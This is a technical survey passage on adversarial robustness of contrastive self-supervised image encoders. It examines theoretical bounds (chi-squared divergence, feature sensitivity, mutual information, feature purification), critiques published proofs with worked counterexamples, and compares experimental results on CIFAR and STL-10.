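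Accuracy results from Luo and colleagues suggest that augmentation strength matters. The method of Jiang and colleagues reached 37.62% robust accuracy under a standard suite of strong attacks. Luo and colleagues raised this to 44.92% by gradually weakening the augmentation during training and shifting weight towards the attacked pairs, although standard accuracy fell from 79.32% to 75.76%. They attribute the need for strong augmentation early in training to overlap, but their theorem concerns the distance between augmented training images and ordinary test images, and does not use an augmentation graph. *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning* (2023) does not use one either. It bounds the attacked loss by the clean loss plus a measure of how far the attack shifts the distribution of features.

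## Bounding robust loss by clean contrastive loss and the shift in features

The mean-classifier argument starts from an encoder's contrastive loss under attack. In *Robust Contrastive Learning With Theory Guarantee* (2023, revised October 2025), Tran, Tran and colleagues instead start from the loss on clean images and add a penalty for how far an attack can shift the features. They describe their theory as the first to link the two phases under attack, although Zou and Liu's theorem also appeared in 2023. A surprising practical implication is that extra training on clean images should make the finished classifier more robust.

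### The square-root loss

Let $W$ be the weights of a linear classifier and $a$ an attack on that classifier that uses the labels, such as PGD. Tran and colleagues measure downstream robustness by

$$
R_{\mathrm{root}}(f)=\min_W\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sqrt{\mathrm{CE}\big(Wf(a(x)),\,y\big)}\Big],
$$

where CE is the cross-entropy with natural logarithms. The square root is unusual. The proof multiplies the loss by another quantity and then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which squares both. Because of the root, the squared loss is the ordinary cross-entropy, which InfoNCE can bound.

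The square root shrinks large losses. If one image in a hundred has a cross-entropy of 100 and the rest have none, the average cross-entropy is 1 but the average root is only 0.1. A low root loss therefore doesn't guarantee a low cross-entropy under attack, but it limits the error rate. When a classifier gets an image wrong, it assigns the true class a probability of at most a half, so the cross-entropy is at least $\ln 2$ and its root at least 0.83. The robust error rate is therefore at most the root loss divided by 0.83, or 12% in this example.

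### Measuring the shift in features

Write $q$ for the distribution of features over clean images and $q^a$ for their distribution after the attack. The first theorem compares the two with the chi-squared divergence,

$$
D(q^a,q)=\sum_z\frac{\big(q^a(z)-q(z)\big)^2}{q(z)},
$$

with an integral instead of a sum when features are continuous. Suppose the features fall into two bins. Clean images put 0.9 of their mass in the first bin and 0.1 in the second, and the attack changes this to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is $0.3^2/0.9+0.3^2/0.1=0.1+0.9=1$. Both bins change by the same amount, but the rare bin accounts for nine tenths of the total because the divergence divides by the clean mass.

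The theorem states that

$$
R_{\mathrm{root}}(f)\;\le\;\min_W\Big\{\sqrt{L_W(f)}\,\Big(1+\sqrt{D(q^a,q)}\Big)\Big\},
$$

where $L_W(f)$ is the classifier's cross-entropy on clean images. With a divergence of 1, an attack can at most double the root of the clean loss.

To see why, let $\ell(z)$ be the average cross-entropy of images in bin $z$ and split the attacked loss into a clean part and a change:

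$$
\sum_z q^a(z)\sqrt{\ell(z)}=\sum_z q(z)\sqrt{\ell(z)}+\sum_z q(z)\sqrt{\ell(z)}\Big(\frac{q^a(z)}{q(z)}-1\Big).
$$

The first sum is at most $\sqrt{L_W}$, since the average of square roots is at most the square root of the average. The second sum is at most $\sqrt{L_W}\sqrt{D}$ by Cauchy–Schwarz.

If the two bins have losses of 0.1 and 1.9, the clean loss is 0.28 and its root is 0.53, so the bound is 1.06. The actual root loss under attack is $0.6\times0.32+0.4\times1.38$, or 0.74. Most of the slack comes from splitting the sum. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz once to the whole attacked loss replaces the published factor $1+\sqrt D$ with $\sqrt{1+D}$, which is never larger. In the example, this lowers the bound to 0.75.

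### Replacing the classifier with InfoNCE

The next theorem removes the classifier from the right-hand side, so that everything on it depends only on the first phase. Choosing the mean classifier for $W$ and applying Jensen's inequality, as in the mean-classifier argument, gives

$$
R_{\mathrm{root}}(f)\;\le\;\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{clean}}(f)+A_k}\;\Big(1+\max_{a}\sqrt{D(q^a,q)}\Big).
$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is InfoNCE on clean images, and the maximum runs over every way of moving images by at most $\varepsilon$. The constant $A_k$, which is roughly $-\ln k$ when there are many negatives, corrects for the positive becoming harder to pick as $k$ grows while the number of classes stays fixed. Like Arora and colleagues' model, this part of the theory assumes independent positives, but it avoids the factor $1/(1-\tau_k)$, as the overlap theorem does.

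The constant is wrong as printed. An encoder that maps every image to the same vector is a counterexample. Its InfoNCE is $\ln(k+1)$, so the first factor is close to zero, and no attack can shift its features. The theorem would then imply a robust loss near zero, but a classifier on these features can only guess, and with ten equally common classes its root loss is $\sqrt{\ln 10}$, or 1.52. The error is in the appendix, which replaces an average over classes with a sum without adding the necessary $\ln 10$. Adding $\ln M$ for $M$ equally common classes corrects the inequality, and for the constant encoder the corrected bound is exact in the limit of many negatives.

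The remaining error term shrinks like $1/\sqrt k$, but the appendix multiplies it by a constant of about $e^{4/t}$. At a temperature of 0.5, that constant is nearly 3,000, so reducing the term to 1 requires about nine million negatives. Raising the temperature shrinks the constant but also keeps the loss from getting small. At $t=0.5$, the mean-classifier cross-entropy is 0.68 even when ten classes collapse onto ten unit vectors that are as far apart as possible. The square root of this loss is 0.83, which gives a bound of 99% on the error rate before accounting for any attack.

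### Sharpness

A learner can measure InfoNCE only on a training sample. To bound the loss on the whole distribution, the theory uses a PAC-Bayes argument, which bounds the average loss of a random cloud of networks instead of the loss of one. The cloud consists of the trained weights $\theta$ plus Gaussian noise. Its average loss on new data is at most its average loss on the sample plus a penalty, which grows with the distance between the cloud and a reference cloud chosen before seeing the data. Nearly all the noise falls within a radius $\rho$ of $\theta$, so the worst training loss within that radius can replace the average:

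$$
L_{\mathrm{clean}}(\theta)\;\le\;\max_{\|\theta'-\theta\|\le\rho}\hat L_n(\theta')+B_n,
\qquad
B_n\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac P2\ln\Big(1+\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\rho^2}\Big),
$$

where $\hat L_n$ is the clean InfoNCE on the $n$ training tuples, $P$ is the number of parameters, and smaller terms are left out of $B_n$. The maximum is large if the loss rises steeply around $\theta$, a property known as sharpness. Moving from the cloud back to the single network at its centre also requires that random noise in the weights doesn't lower the loss on new data. The theorem's unspecified "mild conditions" presumably include this.

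The inequality gives no useful guarantee for ordinary networks. With 11 million parameters (about the size of a ResNet-18), 50,000 tuples and a weight vector no longer than $\rho$, the penalty is about 17,000, while InfoNCE with 1,022 negatives and a temperature of 0.5 can't exceed 11. The inequality does give a reason to try sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing training method that looks for flat regions of the loss. At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance $\rho$ uphill along the gradient, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

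The clean inequality and the sharpness argument come from an earlier paper by an overlapping group, *Sharpness & Shift-Aware Self-Supervised Learning* (Tran, Duong and colleagues, 2023), which developed them for training without attacks. That paper also accounts for the difference between ideal positives and the augmented copies used in real training, a correction the robust theorems lack. It reports that the resulting features resist FGSM, a weak attack that takes a single gradient step.

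### When the divergence is infinite, and when it misses the attack

The chi-squared divergence is infinite if an attack moves any mass to a place where clean features never occur. It can also be very large where clean features are rare. If a region holds a millionth of the clean mass and the attack moves 1% of images into it, that region alone contributes about 100 to the divergence, and the factor is 11. Since the theorem takes the maximum over all permitted attacks, such regions affect the bound whenever one of those attacks can move images into them.

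The opposite failure, a bound below the actual loss, is more serious. Suppose there are two equally common classes, the encoder maps one to a unit vector $u$ and the other to $-u$, and a small perturbation can turn either feature into the other. An attacker who swaps them leaves half the images at each vector, so the divergence is zero, but the mean classifier now gets every image wrong. At a temperature of 0.5, its cross-entropy on clean images is 0.018, so the bound for this attack is $\sqrt{0.018}$, or 0.13, while its actual root loss is 2.0. Every other linear classifier also exceeds the bound, because the best option against an attacker who can choose either feature is to guess, which gives a root loss of 0.83. Taking the maximum over attacks raises the bound only to 0.27, because the largest divergence, from moving everything to one vector, is 1.

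The appendix excludes this case with an assumption that the theorem doesn't display. It writes the joint distribution of attacked features and labels as

$$
q^a(z,y)=q(y\mid z)\,q^a(z).
$$

Under this assumption, an attacked image takes the label that clean images with its new feature usually have. If an attack gives a picture of a dog the features of a cat, the picture counts as a cat, and a classifier that labels it "cat" is correct. The assumption therefore rules out the attacks that robust training is meant to stop.

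Tran and colleagues also state the theorem for images instead of features, but neither version gives a useful guarantee against a strong attack. The label assumption is more plausible for images, since a slightly altered picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. But attacked images contain noise patterns that natural photographs practically never have, so the divergence between clean and attacked images is likely to be infinite or enormous. Using features can make the divergence finite, but only because the encoder may give images with different labels the same feature, and then the label assumption fails.

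### Attacking the positive

A separate theorem keeps track of which image belongs with which. It uses InfoNCE with a clean anchor, clean negatives and an attacked positive, written $L^a_{\mathrm{con}}$, and a milder divergence $D_1(q^a,q)=\sum_z|q^a(z)-q(z)|$, which never exceeds 2:

$$
R_{\mathrm{root}}(f)\;\le\;\sqrt{\max_a\Big\{L^a_{\mathrm{con}}(f)+\big(\tfrac1t+e^{1/t}\big)D_1(q^a,q)\Big\}+A_k}\,.
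$$

Here the swap produces a high contrastive loss, because the anchor's feature is $u$ and its attacked positive's is $-u$, which gives the pair the lowest possible similarity. With many negatives, the right-hand side after the $\ln M$ correction is at least 2.0 even if the divergence contributes nothing. This matches the mean classifier's root loss under the swap.

The published proof leaves two points unresolved. Its weight vectors are the average features of attacked images, even though the attack depends on the weights. It also sums the divergence class by class, whereas the theorem's notation suggests a single comparison of all clean features with all attacked ones.

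Using the means of clean features avoids both problems. The cross-entropy of an attacked image then has two parts. The first is its similarity to the mean of its own class, which on average equals the similarity between a clean anchor and an attacked positive. The second compares the image with all the classes. In this second part, $L^a_{\mathrm{con}}$ uses the clean anchor instead of the attacked image, and replacing one with the other adds at most $D_1/t$ to the loss when features have length 1. So the theorem holds with the overall divergence and with $1/t$ in place of $1/t+e^{1/t}$. At $t=0.5$, this factor is 2 instead of 9.4, and the penalty in the two-bin example, where $D_1=0.6$, falls from 5.6 to 1.2.

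The theorem thus covers an attack on the positive alone, which the mean-classifier argument couldn't. The divergence appears in the bound because the attacked feature is never compared with a negative.

The final theorem takes a weighted average of the two bounds, with weight $\lambda$ on the bound with attacked positives and $1-\lambda$ on the bound with clean loss. An average of two upper bounds is never lower than the smaller one, so averaging does not strengthen the guarantee. It is useful because it combines clean InfoNCE, sharpness, attacked InfoNCE and divergence in one expression that a training method can imitate. The explicit clean loss term comes only from the bound that needs the label assumption. The bound with attacked positives includes clean loss indirectly, because the permitted attacks include leaving every image unchanged.

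### GSA-RSL

Tran and colleagues turned the expression into a method called GSA-RSL. It adds a discriminator, a small classifier that learns to tell clean features from attacked ones. For each batch the method

1. makes two augmented views of every image;
2. runs PGD on the second view, seeking both a high InfoNCE loss and features that the discriminator recognises as attacked;
3. updates the discriminator on the clean and attacked features;
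4. updates the encoder to lower the attacked InfoNCE, lower the clean InfoNCE with SAM, and make the two kinds of features harder to tell apart.

The discriminator is a proxy for $D_1$, which is hard to estimate directly. An ideal discriminator measures a related quantity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and a weaker one underestimates it. The discriminator in GSA-RSL has only one layer, so it can detect only differences that a linear boundary can pick up. Its input is the output of the projection head, which the downstream classifier never uses. Like the overall divergence, the discriminator would also miss a swap of two classes, so detecting a swap depends on the attacked InfoNCE loss.

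The experiments use a ResNet-18 with $\varepsilon=8/255$. Robust accuracy below is measured with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks that none of the methods used in training. The linear probes were trained only on clean images. For STL-10, another set of photographs, the encoder was trained on CIFAR-10 and only the probe was trained on STL-10. Fan and colleagues proposed AdvCL to improve the transfer of robustness between phases.

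| Method | CIFAR-10 standard | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 standard | CIFAR-100 robust | STL-10 standard | STL-10 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 76.35% | 34.23% | 37.30% | 13.69% | 57.74% | 23.44% |
| CLAE | 76.53% | 34.62% | 37.92% | 13.31% | 57.64% | 22.50% |
| GSA-RSL | 85.08% | 38.60% | 54.21% | 14.37% | 69.83% | 24.61% |
| AdvCL | 86.53% | 39.76% | 49.62% | 16.54% | 69.01% | 24.06% |
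| AdvCL with GSA-RSL | 90.03% | 40.82% | 57.09% | 16.81% | 74.19% | 24.82% |

GSA-RSL beats RoCL and CLAE in every comparison, but its gains are mostly on clean images. On CIFAR-100, its standard accuracy is 17 points higher than RoCL's, while its robust accuracy is less than one point higher. Training the probe on attacked images raises GSA-RSL's robust accuracy to 41.02% on CIFAR-10, 15.35% on CIFAR-100 and 28.24% on STL-10, compared with 37.07%, 14.07% and 25.74% for RoCL.

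The RoCL baseline in the table looks weak. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, GSA-RSL reaches 41.69% robust accuracy with a probe trained on clean images and 46.19% with one trained on attacked images. Kim and colleagues' own experiments with RoCL gave 40.27% and 47.69%. The comparison is rough because the training schedules and attack settings may differ, but it suggests that much of GSA-RSL's advantage in the table comes from how the baseline was run.

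Later results are well above all of these. *3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports improving the best AutoAttack result for self-supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10 by 16.19% and beating the best supervised method by 11.25%.

### How much comes from the clean loss

Without SAM and the discriminator, GSA-RSL trains on just the clean and attacked InfoNCE losses together. On CIFAR-10, this version reaches 84.44% standard accuracy and 40.91% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 85.08% and 41.69% for the full method. The two additions together therefore raise standard accuracy by 0.64 points and robust accuracy by 0.78 points. Adding only SAM brings robust accuracy to 41.04%, and adding only the discriminator brings it to 41.51%. Each result is a single figure with no measure of spread, so gaps of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

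Another set of runs omitted SAM and the discriminator and varied the weight on the clean loss. The last column is robust accuracy divided by standard accuracy, roughly the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack.

| Weight on clean loss | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.54% | 38.97% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 77.54% | 40.72% | 53% |
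| 1 | 81.14% | 41.08% | 51% |
| 2 | 84.80% | 41.78% | 49% |

Raising the weight on the clean loss from 0 to 2 increased standard accuracy by 14.3 points and robust accuracy by 2.8 points, several times the effect of SAM and the discriminator. Adding both SAM and the discriminator changed robust accuracy by 0.04 points at a weight of 2 and lowered it by 0.67 points at a weight of 0.5. On CIFAR-100, the clean loss also raised standard accuracy, from 26.23% to 43.36%, and robust accuracy, from 13.86% to 17.06%.

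The additions also do little for methods that already have a clean loss. Adding GSA-RSL to Jiang and colleagues' best version of ACL raised standard accuracy from 76.63% to 77.34% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.40% to 35.58%. On three newer variants of ACL, AutoAttack accuracy with a clean probe rose by between 0.5 and 1.4 points. These gains are small but all positive, so SAM and the discriminator probably help a little.

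Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) provide some independent support for the idea behind the discriminator. In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, they found large differences between the representations of clean and attacked inputs in networks trained without attacks. Adversarial training reduced these differences, and greater similarity, particularly near the end of the network, was associated with greater robustness. This is consistent with penalizing the shift in features, but it doesn't show that either divergence in the theorems is the right way to measure that shift.

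### Does clean loss help robustness?

Tran and colleagues contrast their result with supervised adversarial training, where putting more weight on clean images tends to raise standard accuracy but lower robustness. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) summarises two explanations for this trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues showed that the two goals conflict for certain data distributions, and Ilyas and colleagues attributed the trade-off to features that predict the label but change under small perturbations. *FrameShield* (2025), a detector of unusual events in video, provides an example. Replacing its standard adversarial loss with TRADES, a loss that balances clean accuracy against stability under attack, slightly raised accuracy on clean video but noticeably reduced robustness on every dataset.

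Supervised experiments do not always show the usual trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026), doubling the sampling weight on clean CIFAR-10 images raised a ResNet-18's standard accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77% and its robust accuracy at $\varepsilon=8/255$ from 43.45% to 44.85%. In the larger WideResNet-28-10, the same change raised standard accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered robust accuracy from 48.27% to 46.63%.

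The contrastive result has a simpler explanation than the theorem. A classifier can hardly be robust on an image that it gets wrong without an attack. With no clean loss, the encoder supports only 70.54% standard accuracy, about 11 points below Kim and colleagues' figure for supervised adversarial training. Clean training therefore has a lot of room to improve the separation of classes, and some of the newly correct images will also stay correct under attack. In the runs above, robust accuracy rises by about one point for every five points of standard accuracy. The share of correct images that stay correct under attack falls from 55% to 49%, and on CIFAR-100 from 53% to 39%. So there is a trade-off in the contrastive case too, but the gain in standard accuracy outweighs it.

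Clean contrastive training may also be a better starting point than clean supervised training. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* compared seven self-supervised models with a supervised one and found the self-supervised models generally more robust on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on other datasets with linear probes. But a model needs little robustness to outperform a supervised model trained without attacks, and SimCLR, which uses only the clean loss, had almost none in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Robust accuracy must therefore fall once the clean loss has enough weight relative to the attacked loss. In the published runs, robust accuracy is still rising at a weight of 2, the highest tested.

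## What makes features robust, and what a later classifier inherits

A linear classifier computes class scores by multiplying features by weights, so if the weights are small and an attack barely changes the features, the scores barely change either. This holds however the encoder was trained and, unlike the mean-classifier theorem, does not require latent classes or a contrastive loss. The argument treats robustness as a measurable property of the encoder, but does not establish how training could produce that property.

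### Feature shift

Let $w_j$ be the weight vector for class $j$. The cross-entropy of an image with label $y$ and feature vector $z$ is

$$
\ell(z)=\ln\sum_j e^{(w_j-w_y)^\top z}.
$$

Its gradient is $\sum_j p_j(w_j-w_y)$, where $p_j$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $j$. This is a weighted average of difference vectors, so it is no longer than the longest of them, which is at most twice the length of the longest weight vector. Moving the features by a distance $r$ therefore raises the loss by at most $2r\max_j\|w_j\|$. Averaging over images gives

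$$
\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\delta \ell(f(x+\delta))\Big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x))\big]\;\le\;2\max_j\|w_j\|\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\delta\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\Big].
$$

Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) proved this in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* for every loss whose change is at most a fixed multiple of the change in the scores. They call the last factor the adversarial sensitivity score. It doesn't depend on labels, so a developer can estimate it on unlabelled images from the new task before fitting any classifier. Estimating it from $n$ images adds an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, provided those images were not used in training.

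The score compares each attacked image with its own original, so it detects when an attack swaps two classes, which a divergence between whole distributions misses. If the features of the two classes are at $u$ and $-u$, the swap moves every feature by 2.

A low score is not enough to show that a classifier will perform well under attack. Dividing all features by ten and multiplying the classifier's weights by ten cuts the score tenfold but leaves the classifier exactly as vulnerable. A constant encoder has a score of zero, but its features are useless for classification. The bound covers only the extra loss under attack, so the clean loss must also be low.

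Nern and colleagues tested the bound on two encoders from supervised adversarial training, one on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They fitted linear classifiers for CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey clothing images) and Intel Image (photographs of landscapes and buildings). The limit $\varepsilon$ was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 encoder and 1/255 for the ImageNet encoder. The bound in the table is the sensitivity times twice the weight norm.

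| Encoder and task | Sensitivity | Bound on extra loss | Measured extra loss | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 8.6 | 0.74 | 70.9% | 42.2% |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 19.4 | 0.80 | 84.0% | 56.2% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 1.05 | 6.5 | 0.47 | 78.5% | 56.8% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 59.7 | 4.14 | 92.4% | 15.8% |
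| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 213 | 9.4 | 87.2% | 0% |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 2.75 | 7.7 | 0.14 | 91.2% | 85.3% |

The bound is 12 to 55 times too large. A classifier that guesses among ten classes has a loss of only 2.3, so none of these values guarantees anything. The sensitivity score is still a useful warning that an encoder can be unstable on images unlike those it trained on. The second encoder, trained on ImageNet, has a sensitivity of 1.27 there, but this rises to 15.7 on enlarged CIFAR-10 images and 53.2 on enlarged Fashion-MNIST images, and its robust accuracy collapses on both.

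The classifier's weights matter too. Nern and colleagues kept the CIFAR-100 encoder unchanged and penalised large weights in the CIFAR-10 classifier on top of it. The weight norm fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the extra loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46.

A second result concerns single decisions. An attack changes the margin between classes $y$ and $j$ by $(w_y-w_j)^\top$ times the feature shift, so the classifier keeps its decision $y$ if, for every other class $j$,

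$$
\max_\delta\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\;<\;\frac{(w_y-w_j)^\top f(x)}{\|w_y-w_j\|}.
$$

For the CIFAR-100 encoder on CIFAR-10, 13.4% of test images met this condition, while 42.2% withstood PGD. For the ImageNet encoder on Intel Image, the figures were 56.2% and 85.3%. As expected, every image that met the condition withstood PGD. But the researchers also used PGD to estimate the largest shift, so even the 13.4% is not certified.

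All of this assumes a frozen encoder. Fine-tuning the whole CIFAR-100 network on clean CIFAR-10 images raised standard accuracy from 70.9% to 94.2% and sensitivity from 0.98 to 8.93, but reduced robust accuracy from 42.2% to 3.9%. The ImageNet encoder started with little robustness on CIFAR-10, and its robust accuracy rose from 15.8% to 38.4%.

### How much information survives an attack

Small feature shifts are sufficient for a small extra loss. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, looked for something necessary, a property without which no classifier of any kind can be robust. They used mutual information,

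$$
I(X;Z)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}\Big],
$$

which measures how much a feature vector $Z$ reveals about the image $X$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Their representation vulnerability $V_\varepsilon(f)$ is the largest drop in $I(X;f(X))$ that an attacker can cause by moving every image by at most $\varepsilon$. For $M$ equally common classes, every classifier $h$ on the encoder satisfies

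$$
\text{robust error of }h\;\ge\;1-\frac{I(X;f(X))-V_\varepsilon(f)+\ln 2}{\ln M}.
$$

The inequality follows from two standard facts, applied when the attacker chooses the perturbations that leave the least information. First, the features of the perturbed images carry no more information about the label than about the images themselves. Second, by Fano's inequality, a guess among $M$ equally common labels, based on $I$ nats of information about the label, is wrong with probability at least $1-(I+\ln 2)/\ln M$.

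Zhu and colleagues estimated these quantities for CIFAR-10 classifiers, treating the final class scores as the features. For ordinary networks, the information left after an attack was close to zero, which caps robust accuracy at about 30%, and the measured accuracy was also close to zero. For adversarially trained networks, the caps were around 75% and the measured accuracies around 50%. The best of them kept 1.08 nats of information, which gives a cap of $(1.08+0.69)/2.30$, or 77%.

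These caps probably aren't true limits. The information that a deterministic encoder keeps about its input equals the entropy of its outputs, so a network that gives 10,000 test images 10,000 different score vectors keeps 9.2 nats, and the floor vanishes above 1.61. To reduce that information, an attacker would have to make the outputs of different images identical, not just similar. The estimate of 1.08 nats reflects what a small auxiliary network could detect, and the search for the worst perturbation was also approximate.

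High surviving information is also not sufficient for robustness. An attacker who swaps the features of two classes destroys no information, so the vulnerability is zero even though every decision is wrong. With two classes, the floor is never above zero, because $\ln 2/\ln 2$ is already 1.

Zhu and colleagues have a tighter result for a toy case, in which each of two classes is a Gaussian cloud and the encoder outputs only a plus or minus sign. There the vulnerability and the gap between robust and standard error pin each other down. If the gap is 0.2, the vulnerability lies between 0.03 and 0.12 bits. (The published inequality has its two ends the wrong way round, because the proof drops a factor of one half.)

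Their training experiment supports the broader claim that a good classifier can't compensate for a bad encoder. On a small encoder trained without labels or attacks, an adversarially trained two-layer classifier reached 15.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its standard accuracy fell to 29.8%. When the encoder was trained to preserve information under attack, again without labels, the same kind of classifier reached 31.5% robust and 52.3% standard accuracy. Full supervised adversarial training of the same architecture gave 40.5% robust and 70.7% standard accuracy.

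### InfoNCE as an estimate of information

InfoNCE connects to this through a bound that van den Oord and colleagues proved when they introduced the loss. With $k$ independent negatives, the mutual information between the anchor and its positive is at least $\ln(k+1)-\mathcal{L}$. A loss of 5 with 1,022 negatives thus guarantees $6.93-5=1.93$ nats. The reason is that the best possible score for telling a true pair from a random one is the log density ratio

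$$
\ln\frac{p(x,x^+)}{p(x)\,p(x^+)},
$$

up to a constant, and the average of this ratio over true pairs is the mutual information by definition.

The same bound holds under attack. If $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the worst-case loss over perturbations of the anchor, then under any fixed way of perturbing the images, the attacked anchor's features share at least $\ln(k+1)-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$ nats with the positive's features, and so carry at least that much information in total. A low attacked loss therefore keeps Zhu and colleagues' floor low. However, the information that survives the attack might describe a photograph's background rather than its class.

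InfoNCE is in one respect a better measure than mutual information, which stays the same when two classes are swapped because it doesn't depend on how the features encode an image.

### From contrastive loss to feature shift

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation*, used the same quantity, $\ln(k+1)-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$, to bound the feature shift directly. In their loss the positive is the clean original of the attacked image, so the similarity within a pair measures how far the attack moved the features. For features of length 1, the theorem bounds the extra downstream loss by

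$$
B\sqrt{2-2t\big(\ln(k+1)-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}\big)},
$$

where $B$ limits how fast the classifier's loss can change as the features move. For a linear classifier $B$ can be $2\max_j\|w_j\|$, as above.

InfoNCE is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, minus the pair's similarity divided by $t$. The denominator has $k+1$ terms, and its logarithm averages at least $\ln(k+1)$ as long as the similarities don't average below zero. The mean similarity of a pair is therefore at least $t(\ln(k+1)-\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}})$. Two unit vectors with similarity $s$ are $\sqrt{2-2s}$ apart, which gives the square root in the theorem.

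The tightness of this bound depends on how the features are arranged. With 1,022 negatives, $t=0.5$ and an encoder whose features never move under attack, the square root is 0.08 if the features of different images are all at right angles, close to the true shift of zero. If the features instead form ten tight, evenly spaced clusters, one per class, the square root is 0.62, though the true shift is still zero. Negatives from the anchor's own class raise the loss, and the bound grows with the loss whether or not an attack caused the increase. The bound is therefore loosest for the arrangement that is best for a classifier.

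The theorem also has a simpler form, in which the extra loss is at most a constant times $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}$. The appendix describes the argument for this form as informal. Such a constant trivially exists, because features of length 1 can't move by more than 2 and InfoNCE with the positive in its denominator never reaches zero.

To protect a large image model without retraining it, Liu and colleagues placed a small auto-encoder (a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it) in front of the frozen model. They trained the auto-encoder to reconstruct images well and to keep the contrastive loss low under attack. The classifier in the theorem is then everything after the compressed code, including the large model, which had no robust training, so $B$ may be enormous.

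A counterexample proves that a low reconstruction error under attack doesn't guarantee a robust classifier. The auto-encoder copies its input, so an attack changes the reconstruction by at most $\varepsilon$, but the classifier is right only at the exact training points and wrong everywhere around them. This classifier's $B$ is so large that the contrastive bound would be useless too, so the example doesn't show that a contrastive loss is the better choice.

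The experiments suggest that it is. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 1.2% for the large model alone, 7.7% when it was placed behind an auto-encoder trained on attacked reconstruction, and 40.3% behind the contrastive auto-encoder. Standard accuracy was 91.6%, 88.0% and 79.3%, respectively. The exact figures are somewhat doubtful. With the contrastive auto-encoder, robust accuracy was 48.0% under 10 steps of PGD, so the attack had probably not converged by 20, and it was 66.1% under AutoAttack, which is normally the harder test. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack (18.3%) than under 20-step PGD (56.6%).

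### Sparse data and gated units

These results concern an encoder that already exists. In *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) propose that adversarial training produces a robust encoder through feature purification, which Allen-Zhu and Li developed in 2020 for supervised training. The underlying features in this theory are properties of the data, not outputs of the encoder, so "factors" is a clearer name for them.

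The data model is sparse coding. Each image mixes $d$ factors $x_1,\dots,x_d$, of which only about $s$ are non-zero, with $s$ much smaller than $d$. One can think of wheels, fur, windows and so on, most of them absent from any one photograph. The factors are independent of one another, are as likely to be negative as positive, and have sizes between $1/\sqrt s$ and 1 when present. The network sees only

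$$
z=Qx+\text{noise},
$$

where $Q$ is a rotation that spreads every factor across many pixels. The label depends on a weighted sum $\theta^\top x$ in which every factor counts.

The network has one layer of $H$ hidden units, many more than there are factors. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels, which amounts to a weighted sum $v$ of factors plus some noise, and passes it through a gate:

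$$
\sigma(v)=\begin{cases}v & \text{if } |v|\ge b,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

The threshold $b$ is high enough to block the noise and low enough to let a present factor through. A unit is pure if its weighted sum contains a single factor and mixed if it contains several. Purification means that training turns mixed units into pure ones.

Suppose there are four factors, the output should be their sum, and the threshold is 0.3. One network has a single mixed unit that adds all four factors. Another has four pure units, one per factor, and adds their outputs. An image contains only the first factor, so $x=(1,0,0,0)$, and both networks output 1. An attacker then adds 0.1 to every factor, a perturbation of length 0.2.

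| | Mixed unit | Four pure units |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 added to every factor | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Worst perturbation of length 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

In the mixed network, the present factor opens the gate, which also lets through the changes to the three absent factors. The gates for those factors are closed in the pure network, and 0.1 isn't enough to open them, so the attacker does best to put the whole perturbation on the present factor. Without gates, the two networks would compute the same sum and be equally vulnerable.

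Xing and colleagues prove the general version. To a first approximation, an attack of length $\varepsilon$ shifts the output by $\varepsilon$ times the length of the vector of weights that the open gates expose. With pure units, this vector includes only the weights of the present factors and its length grows like $\sqrt s$, but with $m$ factors per unit it can grow like $\sqrt{ms}$. For 10 present factors and 10 factors per unit, these rates give about 3.2 and 10.

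In the supervised case, many networks come close to the lowest possible clean loss, including some with badly mixed units. But given some limits on width, a network that comes close to the lowest possible adversarial loss must have almost all of its units pure.

### Why contrastive training needs the attack

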